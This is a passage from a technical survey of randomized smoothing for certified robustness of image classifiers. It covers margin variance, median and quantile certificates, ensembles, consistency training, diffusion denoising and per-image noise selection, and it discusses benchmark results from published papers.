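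On Citeseer, a network of scientific papers to be sorted by topic, Schuchardt and colleagues' method gave better combinations of accuracy and robustness than an earlier certificate, in some cases raising accuracy by more than seven percentage points. But the method also applied less noise to the most relevant parts of the input, which they credit for part of the gain. The experiment therefore doesn't measure how much the variance-based certificate contributes by itself.

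### Why log-probability margins can't simply be averaged

The naive bound relies on softmax scores lying between 0 and 1. If margins lay between $-B$ and $B$, rescaling them to $[0, 1]$ would turn a mean margin of 2 into $\frac12 + \frac1B$. At $\sigma = 0.5$, the certified radius would be 0.13 for $B = 10$ and 0.013 for $B = 100$. Log-probability margins are unbounded, so the radius shrinks to zero as $B$ grows to cover them.

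Rare noisy copies with very negative margins cause the problem. Suppose the margin is 2 nearly everywhere but −100,000 on one noisy copy in a million, so the mean is 1.9. A perturbation of length $\sigma$ can make the rare copies 87 times as common, which lowers the mean to about −6.7. A margin of −100,000 is implausible, but a sample of ordinary size can't rule it out.

The formula with the mean and variance doesn't require a range. For a margin with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, it shows that the mean margin stays positive within

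$$R = \sigma\sqrt{\ln(1 + \mu^2/s^2)}$$

With a mean of 2, a standard deviation of 1 and $\sigma = 0.5$, this radius is 0.63. It would be a valid certificate for a classifier that averages logits if the user knew the true mean and variance. But the user can't get reliable bounds on them from a sample, which is also a problem with Chebyshev's and Cantelli's inequalities.

Clipping replaces every margin above $B$ with $B$ and every margin below $-B$ with $-B$. The bounds of Kumar and colleagues then apply, because they hold for scores in any finite range. But the certificate then describes the classifier with clipped margins rather than the original, and the user has to choose $B$.

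### Percentiles of the margin

A percentile requires no clipping, because a rare extreme value barely moves it. *Detection as Regression* (Chiang, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) developed median smoothing for object detectors, which draw boxes around the objects in a picture. The coordinates of a box can vary widely, so the average of many noisy boxes has the same weakness as the average margin.

For any threshold $t$, "the margin is at most $t$" is a yes-or-no question about each noisy copy, so the bound for votes applies to it. If a share $q$ of the copies has a margin of at most $t$, a perturbation of length $r$ can raise this share to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(q) + r/\sigma)$. The median stays at or above $t$ as long as the share below $t$ is no more than one half. Solving for $q$ gives

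$$\text{median margin at } x + \delta \;\ge\; \text{quantile of order } \Phi(-r/\sigma) \text{ of the margins at } x$$

for every perturbation $\delta$ of length at most $r$.

If the margin is again normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, and $\sigma = 0.5$, the order at a distance of 0.5 is $\Phi(-1)$, or 15.9%. That quantile lies one standard deviation below the mean, so the median margin is at least 1. At a distance of 1.0 the order is $\Phi(-2)$, or 2.3%, and the guaranteed median is zero. Cohen and colleagues' formula also gives a radius of 1.0.

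The agreement holds for every margin distribution, because the guaranteed median reaches zero when $\Phi(-r/\sigma)$ equals the share of margins below zero, at $r = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p_A)$. A positive median margin also means that $c$ gets more than half of the votes, so this certificate applies to the usual smoothed classifier. It gives the guaranteed median margin at each distance inside the radius but doesn't enlarge the radius.

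In an earlier section, four very different margin distributions all had a certified radius of 1.0. The median bound distinguishes them:

| Margin distribution at $x$ | Distance 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 2, variance 1 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Normal, mean 20, variance 100 | 20 | 15 | 10 | 5 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 on 97.7% of copies, −0.1 on the rest | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
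| 100 on 97.7% of copies, −1 on the rest | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

For a normally distributed margin, the guaranteed median is $\mu - (s/\sigma)\,r$, which falls by $s/\sigma$ per unit of distance. A lower margin variance therefore slows the loss of confidence as the perturbation grows. The numbers still depend on the scale of the logits. The second row differs from the first only in that every logit is multiplied by ten.

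Other percentiles work the same way. In the first row, the 10th percentile of the margin is at least 0.22 at a distance of 0.25, so at least 90% of the noisy copies there still have margins above about 0.22.

Users can estimate the quantile by sorting the recorded margins and choosing one low enough to allow for sampling error. With 1,000 margins, the 159th smallest is the natural estimate of the 15.9% quantile. To be 99.9% sure that the estimate does not exceed the true quantile, the user takes about the 124th smallest instead. For the normal margin in the example, this typically gives 0.84 instead of 1. The calculation uses the binomial distribution, as it would for a vote count, and requires no assumption about the shape of the margin distribution.

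Chiang and colleagues certified detectors against perturbations of length 0.36 with $\sigma = 0.25$ and 2,000 noisy copies. At those settings, the median of each coordinate must stay between the original 7.5th and 92.5th percentiles. Smoothing lowered their best detector's average precision, a standard accuracy score for detection, from 48.7% to 31.9%. The certified average precision was only 4.2%. An attack on the smoothed detector lowered its recall, the share of objects it found, by just 1.1%. The true robustness is therefore probably much higher than the certified figure, although a stronger attack might have done more damage.

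*Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) extends the idea to outputs that are not single numbers, such as whole images. The method returns the center of the smallest ball that contains at least half of the noisy outputs. As with the median, moving a distant output even farther away has no effect, so the method needs no limit on the outputs.

### Choosing how a margin becomes a score

Averages have one advantage over votes and percentiles, which is that their sampling error can be very small when the scores vary little. The Clopper-Pearson bound works only for votes. For scores between 0 and 1, the usual choice is Hoeffding's inequality, which ignores the variance. Delattre and colleagues instead use the empirical Bernstein inequality. With probability at least $1 - \alpha$, the true average lies below the observed one by at most

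$$\sqrt{\frac{2V\ln(2/\alpha)}{n}} + \frac{7\ln(2/\alpha)}{3(n-1)}$$

where $V$ is the sample variance of the scores. With 10,000 copies and $\alpha = 0.001$, this allowance is 0.0057 if the variance is 0.01, compared with 0.0195 for Hoeffding's inequality. At the maximum variance of 0.25 it is 0.0213, slightly worse than Hoeffding's.

The size of the variance depends partly on the function that turns logits into scores. Delattre and colleagues consider three such functions. With two classes, each is a simple function of the log-probability margin $m$:

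- Hardmax gives $c$ a score of 1 if $m$ is positive and 0 otherwise, so averaging it is the same as counting votes.
- Softmax gives $1/(1 + e^{-m})$, a smooth curve that never quite reaches 0 or 1.
- Sparsemax gives $(1 + m)/2$, cut off at 0 and 1, so it is a rescaled version of the clipped margin with $B = 1$.

Dividing the logits by a temperature close to zero makes softmax and sparsemax almost identical to hardmax. A high temperature brings all scores close to one half, which reduces the variance but also the lead of the winning class.

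Suppose there are two classes and the margin is 5 on 90% of the noisy copies and −0.5 on the rest. With $\sigma = 0.5$ and unlimited samples, the radius $\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\bar h)$ for averaged softmax scores depends on the temperature as follows.

| Temperature | Close to 0 (votes) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.900 | 0.927 | 0.932 | 0.876 | 0.706 |
| Certified radius | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.58 | 0.27 |

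At a temperature of 1, the copies that lose narrowly still contribute 0.38 each, while the scores of the confident wins barely drop. The variance also falls from 0.090 to 0.034. If the wins were narrow and the losses large, the effect would be reversed and counting votes would be best.

Delattre and colleagues' method, Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Randomized Smoothing, chooses the function and the temperature for each input. It runs the network on a first batch of noisy copies, tries the three functions with 50 temperatures between 0.01 and 50, and keeps the combination with the largest certified radius. Every combination uses the same stored logits, so the search requires no further runs of the network. The method then draws a fresh batch to calculate the final radius, as CERTIFY does.

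They tested it on the diffusion-based system of Carlini and colleagues without retraining. The table shows the best certified accuracy across three noise levels at each radius.

| | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, votes | 86.7% | 58.3% | 29.9% | – | – |
| CIFAR-10, chosen function | 88.5% | 60.2% | 32.4% | – | – |
| ImageNet, votes | 79.9% | 69.6% | 51.6% | 25.5% | 14.0% |
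| ImageNet, chosen function | 80.7% | 69.8% | 53.9% | 27.4% | 14.3% |

The gains were about two percentage points on CIFAR-10 and between zero and two on ImageNet. The extra time was negligible on CIFAR-10 and about 9% on ImageNet.

The ImageNet figure at radius 3 does not fit the description of the method. The experiment used 10,000 copies, an error rate of 0.001 and noise levels up to 1. With these settings, the empirical Bernstein bound certifies a radius of at most 2.92, even if every copy has a score of exactly 1. Clopper-Pearson certifies up to 3.20 for unanimous votes, so the method may have used that bound when it chose hardmax.

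Choosing the function separately for each input also weakens the guarantee. The proof shows that the label is constant for a classifier with one fixed function and temperature. On an attacked input, the method could choose a different function or temperature, which might return a different label. A user who wants the certificate to cover the deployed system would need to choose one function and temperature in advance and use them for every input.

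With averaged scores, the user also has to bound the top class's lead over several other classes. *Enhanced Estimation Techniques for Certified Radii in Randomized Smoothing* takes the difference between the top class's score and its strongest rival's score on each noisy copy, then computes one confidence interval for the average difference instead of a separate interval for each class. On CIFAR-10 with 100 copies, this raised the share of images with a certified average difference of at least 0.5 from 15.7% to 17.3%. With 500 copies, the share rose only from 32.2% to 32.9%, so the method mainly helps when there are few copies.

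The same paper also applies $\Phi^{-1}$ to each copy's score and then averages the results, which can overstate the radius. If half the copies score 0.5 and the other half 0.99, this method gives a radius of 1.16σ. The theorem requires averaging the scores first, and applying $\Phi^{-1}$ to their average of 0.745 gives 0.66σ.

### Combining noise with a Lipschitz constant

Smoothing limits how fast an average score can change, even if the network itself is very steep. If the network also has a known Lipschitz constant, the two limits together are stronger than either one. For a class score between 0 and 1 with Lipschitz constant $L$, Delattre and colleagues prove that the Lipschitz constant of the average score is at most

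$$L\,\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{1}{2\sqrt{2}\,L\sigma}\right) \;\le\; \min\!\left(\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}},\; L\right)$$

where erf is the error function, a rescaled form of the normal distribution function.

The proof pairs each noise vector with its mirror image, whose component along the attack direction has the opposite sign. If that component is $z$, the two noisy copies are $2|z|$ apart. The Lipschitz constant limits the difference between their scores to $2L|z|$, and the range of the scores limits it to 1. The formula is the average of the smaller limit, with more weight on pairs that are further apart.

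At $\sigma = 0.5$, noise alone limits the rate of change to 0.80 per unit of distance. If the network's own Lipschitz constant is also 0.80, the combined limit is 0.63, which increases a radius of the form "margin divided by Lipschitz constant" by a little over a quarter. The gain is largest when the two limits are equal, as they are here, and almost nothing when one is much stricter than the other.

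Delattre and colleagues tested the combined bound on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 noisy copies, a noise level of about 0.34 and a network designed to have a Lipschitz constant of 5.

| Source of the Lipschitz bound | Radius 0.14 | Radius 0.25 | Radius 0.5 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network only | 40.0% | 27.2% | 9.2% | 0.004 |
| Noise only | 47.9% | 28.2% | 0.0% | 0.9 |
| Both | 52.6% | 39.1% | 13.5% | 0.9 |

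All three rows divide an average or clean margin by $\sqrt{2}$ times a Lipschitz constant. With noise alone, this rule cannot certify a radius above 1.25σ, or 0.42 here, which explains the zero at radius 0.5. The standard formula with $\Phi^{-1}$ can certify radii up to 3.2σ with the same number of copies. The experiment therefore shows that the combined bound improves on its two parts, but not that it beats the standard formula.

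In their 2025 follow-up, *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, Delattre and colleagues derive a new certified radius from Lipschitz continuity. They conclude that the Lipschitz constant near the input matters most for a tight certificate. A constant for the whole input space has to allow for steep regions that no small perturbation of the input can reach.

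## Raising the radius by reducing the variance of the margin

For a roughly normal margin, the certified radius is $\sigma\mu/s$, where $\sigma$ is the noise level, $\mu$ is the mean margin and $s$ is its standard deviation. A larger radius therefore requires a higher mean, a smaller standard deviation or a higher noise level. Most changes to the network or the noise affect more than one of these. At a fixed noise level, reducing the standard deviation raises the radius only if the mean does not fall by as large a proportion.

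### Averaging several networks

Horváth and colleagues train several networks that differ only in their random seed and average their logits on each noisy copy. They use this ensemble as the base classifier, and the smoothing theorem applies to it unchanged.

Let $v$ be the variance that noise causes in one network's lead over a given rival. Let $\zeta$ be the correlation between two networks' leads when both receive the same noisy copies. The variance of the average of $k$ leads contains $k$ variances and $k(k-1)$ covariances:

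$$\frac{1}{k^2}\Big(k\,v + k(k-1)\,\zeta v\Big) = v\,\frac{1 + \zeta(k-1)}{k} = v\left(\zeta + \frac{1-\zeta}{k}\right)$$

If the networks responded independently, $\zeta$ would be 0 and the variance would fall as $1/k$. If they all responded identically, $\zeta$ would be 1 and averaging would change nothing. For values in between, the variance approaches $\zeta v$ as $k$ grows, because averaging can't remove the part of the response that the networks share. The table shows the effect on the radius of a normal margin for two invented correlations.

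| Number of networks | 1 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 50 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance ratio, $\zeta = 0.5$ | 1 | 0.67 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Radius multiplied by | 1 | 1.22 | 1.29 | 1.35 | 1.40 | 1.41 |
| Variance ratio, $\zeta = 0.2$ | 1 | 0.47 | 0.36 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| Radius multiplied by | 1 | 1.46 | 1.67 | 1.89 | 2.15 | 2.24 |

Using $k$ networks achieves a share $1 - 1/k$ of the possible reduction in variance, whatever the value of $\zeta$. Three networks should therefore achieve 68% of the reduction that fifty do, five networks 82% and ten networks 92%. Horváth and colleagues report the average certified radius (ACR), which is the mean radius over the test images with wrong predictions counted as zero. For noise-trained ResNet20 networks on CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 0.25$, the ACR was 0.434 for one network, 0.486 for three, 0.500 for five, 0.510 for ten and 0.517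 for fifty. Three, five and ten networks gave 63%, 80% and 92% of the gain from fifty, close to the predicted shares of the variance reduction.

The formula assumes that all the networks have the same variances and that every pair has the same correlation. Horváth and colleagues checked this on all 1,225 pairs of 50 networks and found that the observed and modeled covariances were almost indistinguishable.

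Averaging can also raise the mean of the log-probability margin. Suppose the correct class is "cat". On one noisy copy, the first network scores "cat" 1 below "dog" and 3 above "fox", and the second scores it 1 below "fox" and 3 above "dog". Both networks have a margin of −1. After averaging, "cat" leads each rival by 1, so the ensemble correctly classifies a copy that both networks get wrong. The ensemble's margin on a copy is never below the average of its members' margins. A majority vote would lose this benefit because it ignores the size of the leads. With ten of the larger ResNet110 networks, voting gave an ACR of 0.529 and averaging the logits gave 0.541.

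In the modeled example, using 50 times as many noisy copies raised a single network's expected radius by 28%. An ensemble of 50 networks raised the expected radius by 191% with the same amount of computation, because it increases the vote probability itself.

Typical gains are smaller than 191%, because the model's variance includes differences between retrained networks, which don't affect the votes of one fixed network, and because the effect is largest for images near a decision boundary. Over the whole CIFAR-10 test sample, an ensemble of 50 networks raised the ACR by 19%. The next table gives the measured gains for ensembles of ten ResNet110 networks on CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 0.5$ and three ResNet50 networks on ImageNet at $\sigma = 1$.

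| Dataset and training | ACR, best single network | ACR, ensemble | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, noise | 0.535 | 0.648 | 21% |
| CIFAR-10, consistency penalty | 0.708 | 0.756 | 7% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial examples | 0.707 | 0.730 | 3% |
| ImageNet, noise | 0.856 | 0.968 | 13% |
| ImageNet, consistency penalty | 1.022 | 1.108 | 8% |
| ImageNet, adversarial examples | 1.011 | 1.065 | 5% |

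The gains are smaller for networks whose training already makes them more robust to noise, probably because they have less variance left to remove. For the noise-trained CIFAR-10 networks, certified accuracy rose from 65.8% to 69.0% at radius 0 and from 22.0% to 29.8% at radius 1. The benefit therefore came mostly from larger radii for images that a single network already classified correctly.

Ten networks take ten times as much compute to run as one, so a fair comparison gives the single network ten times as many noisy copies. With noise training, the single network's ACR then rose only to 0.552. With the consistency penalty, it rose to 0.752, almost level with the ensemble's 0.756, because the extra copies raised the sampling ceiling. A million copies allowed the single network to certify 14.6% of the images at radius 2, which is impossible with 100,000. The ensemble had higher certified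 accuracy at every smaller radius in the comparison. The ensemble can also save time by skipping the other eight networks whenever the first two agree. At $\sigma = 0.25$, this made certification about three times faster and kept 81% of the gain in ACR.

An ensemble can be worse than its best member if the members differ in quality. On ImageNet, the three networks adversarially trained against attacks of different strengths had certified accuracies of 40.6%, 39.4% and 32.0% at radius 0, while their ensemble had 38.6%. The ensemble still had the highest ACR because its certified accuracy was higher at large radii.

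### When lower variance makes a wrong answer more stable

Reducing the spread of the margins puts more of them on the same side of zero as their mean. If the mean favors the wrong class, reducing the spread takes votes from the correct class.

Suppose there are two classes and the margin of the correct class is normal with a mean of −0.5 and a standard deviation of 1. The correct class wins 31% of the votes, and at $\sigma = 0.5$ the wrong answer has a certified radius of 0.25. Halving the margin's standard deviation cuts the correct class's share to 16% and doubles the wrong answer's radius to 0.5. Certified accuracy doesn't change, because the image counts as an error either way.

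A network that ignores its input and always returns the same logits has a margin with zero variance. Its certified radius is as large as sampling allows on every image, but its accuracy is no better than chance. A method for reducing variance must therefore also keep the mean margin of the correct class positive.

### Averaging over patches of one image

Training several networks takes a lot of compute. *Smooth-Reduce* (Joshi, Pham and colleagues, 2022) instead runs one network on many overlapping patches of the image. For CIFAR-10, it enlarges each image from 32 by 32 pixels to 36 by 36 and cuts out 25 patches of the original size. It then takes either the mean or the maximum of the patches' scores for each class.

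Histograms of the top two classes' scores under noise, plotted for a few example images, showed that an ordinary smoothed network's top-class scores were widely spread. Taking the maximum over patches raised these scores but hardly widened the gap to the second class, because it raised the second class's scores too. Taking the mean raised the top class's scores and narrowed their spread. On video clips, both methods improved the histograms, but the scores remained lower and more variable than for images.

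On CIFAR-10 at $\sigma = 0.5$, the reported certified accuracy at radius 1 rose from 31% to 55% with the maximum and 66% with the mean. These figures are not valid certificates, because the smoothing theorem requires noise to be added to the whole image before any other step, but the published algorithm cuts the patches first and adds separate noise to each one.

Averaging the margin over 25 patches with independent noise can make the stated radius about five times too large. Suppose a linear classifier's margin has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1 at $\sigma = 0.5$, so the decision boundary is at distance 1. Averaging over 25 identical patches keeps the mean at 2 but reduces the standard deviation to 0.2, so the formula gives a radius of 5 even though the boundary is still at distance 1. Averaging cancels most of the independent noise but not the attack, because an attacker's change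 to the picture appears in every patch that covers it.

Adding noise to the whole image before cutting it into patches would fix this, because the patching and averaging would then be part of the base classifier and the theorem would apply. But overlapping patches would share most of their noise, so their margins would be highly correlated, and the ensemble formula predicts a much smaller reduction in variance. The histograms have the same limitation, since some of their narrowing comes from averaging independent noise.

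### Training for consistent margins

Training can reduce the variance without any extra cost when the network is used. The usual starting point is to train on noisy images. For an image $x$ with correct label $y$, this minimizes the average cross-entropy $-\log p_y(x + \varepsilon)$, which rewards a high probability for the correct class on noisy copies. Jeong and Shin (2020), in *Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers*, add a penalty for disagreement between the copies. Let $\bar p_k$ be the average probability of class $k$ over the noise. The full loss is

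$$\mathbb{E}_\varepsilon\Big[-\log p_y(x+\varepsilon) \;-\; \lambda \sum_k \bar p_k \log p_k(x+\varepsilon)\Big]$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is the sum of two parts. One is the average Kullback-Leibler divergence between $\bar p$ and the individual predictions, which is zero only if all copies give the same probabilities. The other is the entropy of $\bar p$, which is lowest when the average prediction puts all its probability on one class. Without the entropy term, a strong penalty often pushed the predictions towards equal probabilities for all classes.

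For example, suppose the classifier gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 on one noisy copy and 0.6 on another, and the only other class is "dog". The average is 0.75 and the penalty is 0.633, of which 0.071 comes from disagreement and 0.562 from entropy. If both probabilities were 0.75, the penalty would be 0.562, all from entropy. If both were 0.9, it would be 0.325.

With two classes and a small spread, the disagreement term is approximately

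$$\tfrac12\,p(1-p)\,\mathrm{Var}[m(x+\varepsilon)]$$

where $p$ is the probability that corresponds to the mean margin. It is therefore a direct penalty on the margin variance, weighted most heavily when the two classes are nearly tied. The same variance costs about 40 times less at a mean margin of 6 than at a mean margin of 2, so a low penalty does not by itself imply a low margin variance.

Jeong and Shin measured the log-probability margin of one handwritten digit under 10,000 draws of noise. The penalty gave lower, more tightly grouped margins than noise training alone. MACER, which trains the network to maximize an approximate certified radius, gave much larger and more widely spread margins. One digit is little evidence, but it shows that a larger radius doesn't require higher confidence. If the mean falls by a third and the standard deviation by half, the radius for a normally distributed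 margin still grows by a third.

The results on the full CIFAR-10 test set at $\sigma = 0.5$ are much stronger evidence:

| Training | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.75 | ACR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 65.7% | 42.8% | 22.0% | 3.9% | 0.525 |
| Penalty, $\lambda = 10$ | 64.8% | 50.9% | 36.4% | 16.1% | 0.725 |
| Penalty, $\lambda = 20$ | 59.0% | 48.7% | 37.8% | 21.0% | 0.737 |

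With $\lambda = 10$, certified accuracy rose by 14 percentage points at radius 1 and fell by only one point at radius 0. Doubling $\lambda$ lowered it by another six points at radius 0 and raised it only slightly at radius 1. The ACR still rose, because it gives great weight to images that already have large radii. On handwritten digits, a penalty of $\lambda = 40$ could produce the degenerate result described above, with the maximum radius on every image and accuracy close to chance.

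On ImageNet at $\sigma = 1$, the penalty lowered certified accuracy at radius 0 from 44% to 41% and raised it at radius 2 from 19% to 25%. The method also takes little compute, since two noisy copies per image are enough. Training on CIFAR-10 took 8.7 hours, compared with 4.6 for noise training, 14.1 for MACER and 23.1 for adversarial training.

The result depends on what the noisy predictions are compared with. Stability training, an older method, compares each one with the prediction for the clean image. It didn't improve the ACR over noise training at any of the three noise levels. Jeong and Shin suggest that it fails because it requires the network to do well on both clean and noisy images, although smoothing uses only noisy ones.

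### Removing the noise before classification

In denoised smoothing, the base classifier is a denoiser followed by an ordinary classifier, so the certificate remains valid even when a poor denoiser reduces the vote probability.

During its training, the diffusion model that Carlini and colleagues use as the denoiser sees images of the form $\sqrt{\alpha}\,x$ plus noise with variance $1 - \alpha$, where $\alpha$ decreases from step to step, and learns to recover $x$. Each vote then takes four steps:

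1. Add Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the image.
2. Find the diffusion step at which $(1-\alpha)/\alpha = \sigma^2$ and multiply the noisy image by $\sqrt{\alpha}$, so that it looks like a training image for that step.
3. Run the diffusion model once to estimate the clean image.
4. Classify the estimate.

The diffusion model takes pixel values from −1 to 1 rather than the usual 0 to 1, which doubles all distances. Noise of 0.5 on the usual scale therefore becomes noise of 1, which corresponds to $\alpha = 0.5$.

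Good denoising should raise the mean margin and reduce its spread, but Carlini and colleagues report accuracies, not margins. Their CIFAR-10 classifier labels 97.9% of clean images correctly. On denoised images, its accuracy is 85.5% at $\sigma = 0.25$, 72.3% at 0.5 and 44.8% at 1, so the denoiser clearly can't restore what heavy noise has destroyed.

At high noise levels, a denoiser can also invent content. Diffusion models normally generate images in many small steps, adding fresh noise at each one. When Carlini and colleagues denoised in this way, the results were sharp and realistic but sometimes showed a different object from the original. Denoising in a single step gave blurrier but more faithful images. An invented object harms the margin more than blur does, because it can give a rival class a large lead. A later type of sampler that adds no fresh noise did better than a single step,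 raising one classifier's accuracy at $\sigma = 1$ from 35.8% to 53.8%, but it needed 35 runs of the diffusion model for each noisy copy.

Diffusion models also benefit from training on many noise levels. When Carlini and colleagues trained one only on noise of 0.5, the classifier's accuracy at that level was 60.1%, compared with 72.3% with the standard diffusion model.

Even an accurate denoised image differs from a real photograph in ways that can mislead the classifier. Fine-tuning the classifier on denoised images reduces this problem. For a network trained only on CIFAR-10, fine-tuning raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 55.7% to 63.8%. A larger classifier pretrained on more data gained less, from 63.0% to 65.5%, because it already handled denoised images better. The 2025 method of Hedayatnia and colleagues, described in the first section, concentrates the fine-tuning on the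 denoiser's most harmful errors.

Horváth and colleagues combined denoising with averaging by putting four different denoisers in front of a single classifier and averaging the resulting logits. This raised the ACR on CIFAR-10 to 0.445, from 0.378 for the best single denoiser, without training any new network.

### Why the best noise level differs between images

The noise level multiplies the radius, but it also changes the mean and spread of the margin. The invented figures below show how two images can need different noise levels.

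| Noise level | Image A: mean, standard deviation | Radius | Image B: mean, standard deviation | Radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 3.0, 1.0 | 0.75 | 4.0, 1.2 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 | 1.5, 1.2 | 0.63 | 3.6, 1.5 | 1.20 |
| 1.0 | 0.2, 1.4 | 0.14 | 2.8, 1.8 | 1.56 |

Image A might show a small bird that disappears under heavy noise, so its mean margin collapses. Image B might show a large, simple object. Its mean margin falls slowly and its standard deviation grows proportionally much less than the noise, so its radius keeps growing.

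The number of noisy copies sampled per input limits the certified radius, and this limit strongly affects which noise level looks best over a whole test set. Carlini and colleagues used 10,000 noisy copies on ImageNet, which limits the radius to 3.2σ.

| Noise level | Largest possible radius | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 82.8% | 71.1% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
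| 0.5 | 1.60 | 77.1% | 67.8% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 3.20 | 60.0% | 50.0% | 42.0% | 35.5% | 29.5% | 13.1% |

At every radius in the table, the lowest noise level that can certify that radius gives the highest certified accuracy. At radius 3, certified accuracy was 13.1%, well below the 21.2% that Horváth and colleagues had reached with ensembles, which fits with the denoiser's problems at high noise levels.

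Certifying each image at several noise levels and keeping the largest radius isn't valid, because a slightly altered image could lead to a different noise level and so to a different label.

### Choosing a noise level for each image with a proof

Dual Randomized Smoothing, which Sun and colleagues published in December 2025, solves this problem by also certifying the choice of noise level. It works in two stages:

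1. A network called the variance estimator classifies the image by the noise level that suits it best, for example 0.25, 0.5 or 1. The method smooths this network with a fixed noise level of 1, which gives a radius $R_\sigma$ within which the choice can't change.
2. An ordinary smoothed classifier uses the chosen noise level to label the image, which gives the usual certified radius $R_c$.

The system's certified radius is the smaller of $R_\sigma$ and $R_c$. Within this distance, every altered image receives the same noise level, so the system behaves like a smoothed classifier with a fixed noise level, and the standard theorem applies. If the choice of noise level 0.5 is certified up to a distance of 0.8 and the label up to 1.1, the final radius is 0.8.

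Both certificates depend on sampling, so each receives half of the permitted error rate. This split reduces the radius very little. For example, with 100,000 copies, an observed vote share of 0.99 and $\sigma = 1$, the radius falls from 2.290 to 2.288.

To train the estimator, Sun and colleagues certify each training image at every noise level, using only 100 noisy copies. They convert the resulting radii into target probabilities with a softmax function, so that the loss is larger when the estimator chooses a level with a much smaller radius. If an image has radii of 0, 1.6 and 0, the targets are 0.14, 0.71 and 0.14, which strongly favor the middle level. If the radii are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, any level is acceptable, so the targets are nearly equal at 0.32, 0.36 and 0.32. The training also uses Jeong and Shin's consistency penalty to make the choice of noise level more stable, which increases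 $R_\sigma$. Finally, Sun and colleagues fine-tune the classifier at the noise levels that the estimator chooses.

They compare the method with the earlier Multiscale, which starts at the highest noise level and moves to a lower one if it can't certify the image. The results below are for CIFAR-10 with 10,000 copies. The fixed-noise classifiers are those of Carlini and colleagues without fine-tuning.

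| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise, 0.25 | 86.6% | 57.0% | 35.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Fixed noise, 0.5 | 73.5% | 49.5% | 38.2% | 19.5% | 0% |
| Fixed noise, 1.0 | 48.0% | 32.2% | 25.2% | 14.5% | 4.9% |
| Multiscale | 76.5% | 39.2% | 28.5% | 16.0% | 5.3% |
| Dual Randomized Smoothing | 70.5% | 45.3% | 34.2% | 17.8% | 6.7% |

The dual method beats Multiscale at every radius in the table except 0. Sun and colleagues describe the gains at radii 0.5 and 0.75 as 15.6% and 20.0%, but these are relative figures, and each gain is about six percentage points. A fixed noise level of 0.5 has a higher certified accuracy than the dual method at every radius up to 1.25, but the dual method can also certify larger radii. Part of its success at larger radii comes from fine-tuning, without which its certified accuracy at radius 2 was 3.5%, below the 4.9% for a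 fixed noise level of 1.

On ImageNet, the method chooses between noise levels of 0.5 and 1:

| Method | Radius 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed noise, 0.5 | 74.4% | 64.4% | 52.4% | 34.8% | 0% |
| Fixed noise, 1.0 | 56.0% | 47.8% | 37.4% | 29.4% | 24.0% |
| Multiscale | 75.0% | 55.8% | 41.0% | 30.8% | 25.2% |
| Dual Randomized Smoothing | 74.0% | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

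Here the dual method stays within about four points of the lower noise level up to radius 1.5. At radius 2 it certifies 17.0% of the images, but Multiscale and fixed noise of 1 do better. For a user who cares about only one radius, a single noise level chosen for it is therefore still the better option. The dual method suits a user who needs one system to work reasonably well at many radii.

Adding noise levels can lower certified accuracy. When Sun and colleagues added a fourth level of 0.75 on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy fell at every radius they report. This is plausibly because neighboring levels are harder to tell apart, which splits the estimator's votes and shrinks $R_\sigma$.

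Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 22.6 seconds on one graphics card, compared with 14.1 for ordinary smoothing and an average of 20.2 for Multiscale. Preparation required more computation, as finding the best noise level for each ImageNet training image took 42 hours on 128 graphics cards.

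## Predicting robustness from a single margin

Counting votes takes hundreds or thousands of runs of the network for each input. A single run gives one margin but no information about the margin variance, so it can't determine the certified radius. One margin can still be useful for some networks, where changing the prediction is harder for inputs with larger margins.

### When a threshold separates fragile inputs from robust ones

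Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, study the log-probability margin $m(x)$ on the clean input. Let $d(x)$ be the input-space margin, the distance to the nearest point with a different label. They call a network margin-consistent if the two margins put all inputs in the same order:

$$d(x_1) \le d(x_2) \iff m(x_1) \le m(x_2)$$

An input is fragile at a given radius if its input-space margin is no larger than that radius, and robust otherwise. They prove that a network is margin-consistent if and only if, for every radius, some threshold on $m$ perfectly separates the fragile inputs from the robust ones.

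The proof has two cases. If the two margins rank the inputs in the same order, the threshold can be the log-probability margin of the fragile input with the largest input-space margin. Every other fragile input has a log-probability margin at or below this threshold, and every robust input has one above it. If the rankings disagree, some input has a smaller input-space margin than another but a log-probability margin at least as large. At a radius between their input-space margins, only the first input is fragile, but any threshold that flags it also flags the second.

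A small Lipschitz constant doesn't ensure that images with larger margins are farther from the decision boundary. If the margin's Lipschitz constant is 10, an image with a margin of 1 must be at least 0.1 from the boundary, and an image with a margin of 2 must be at least 0.2 from it. The first image could still be 0.5 away and the second 0.2 away, so the image with the larger margin would be closer to the boundary.

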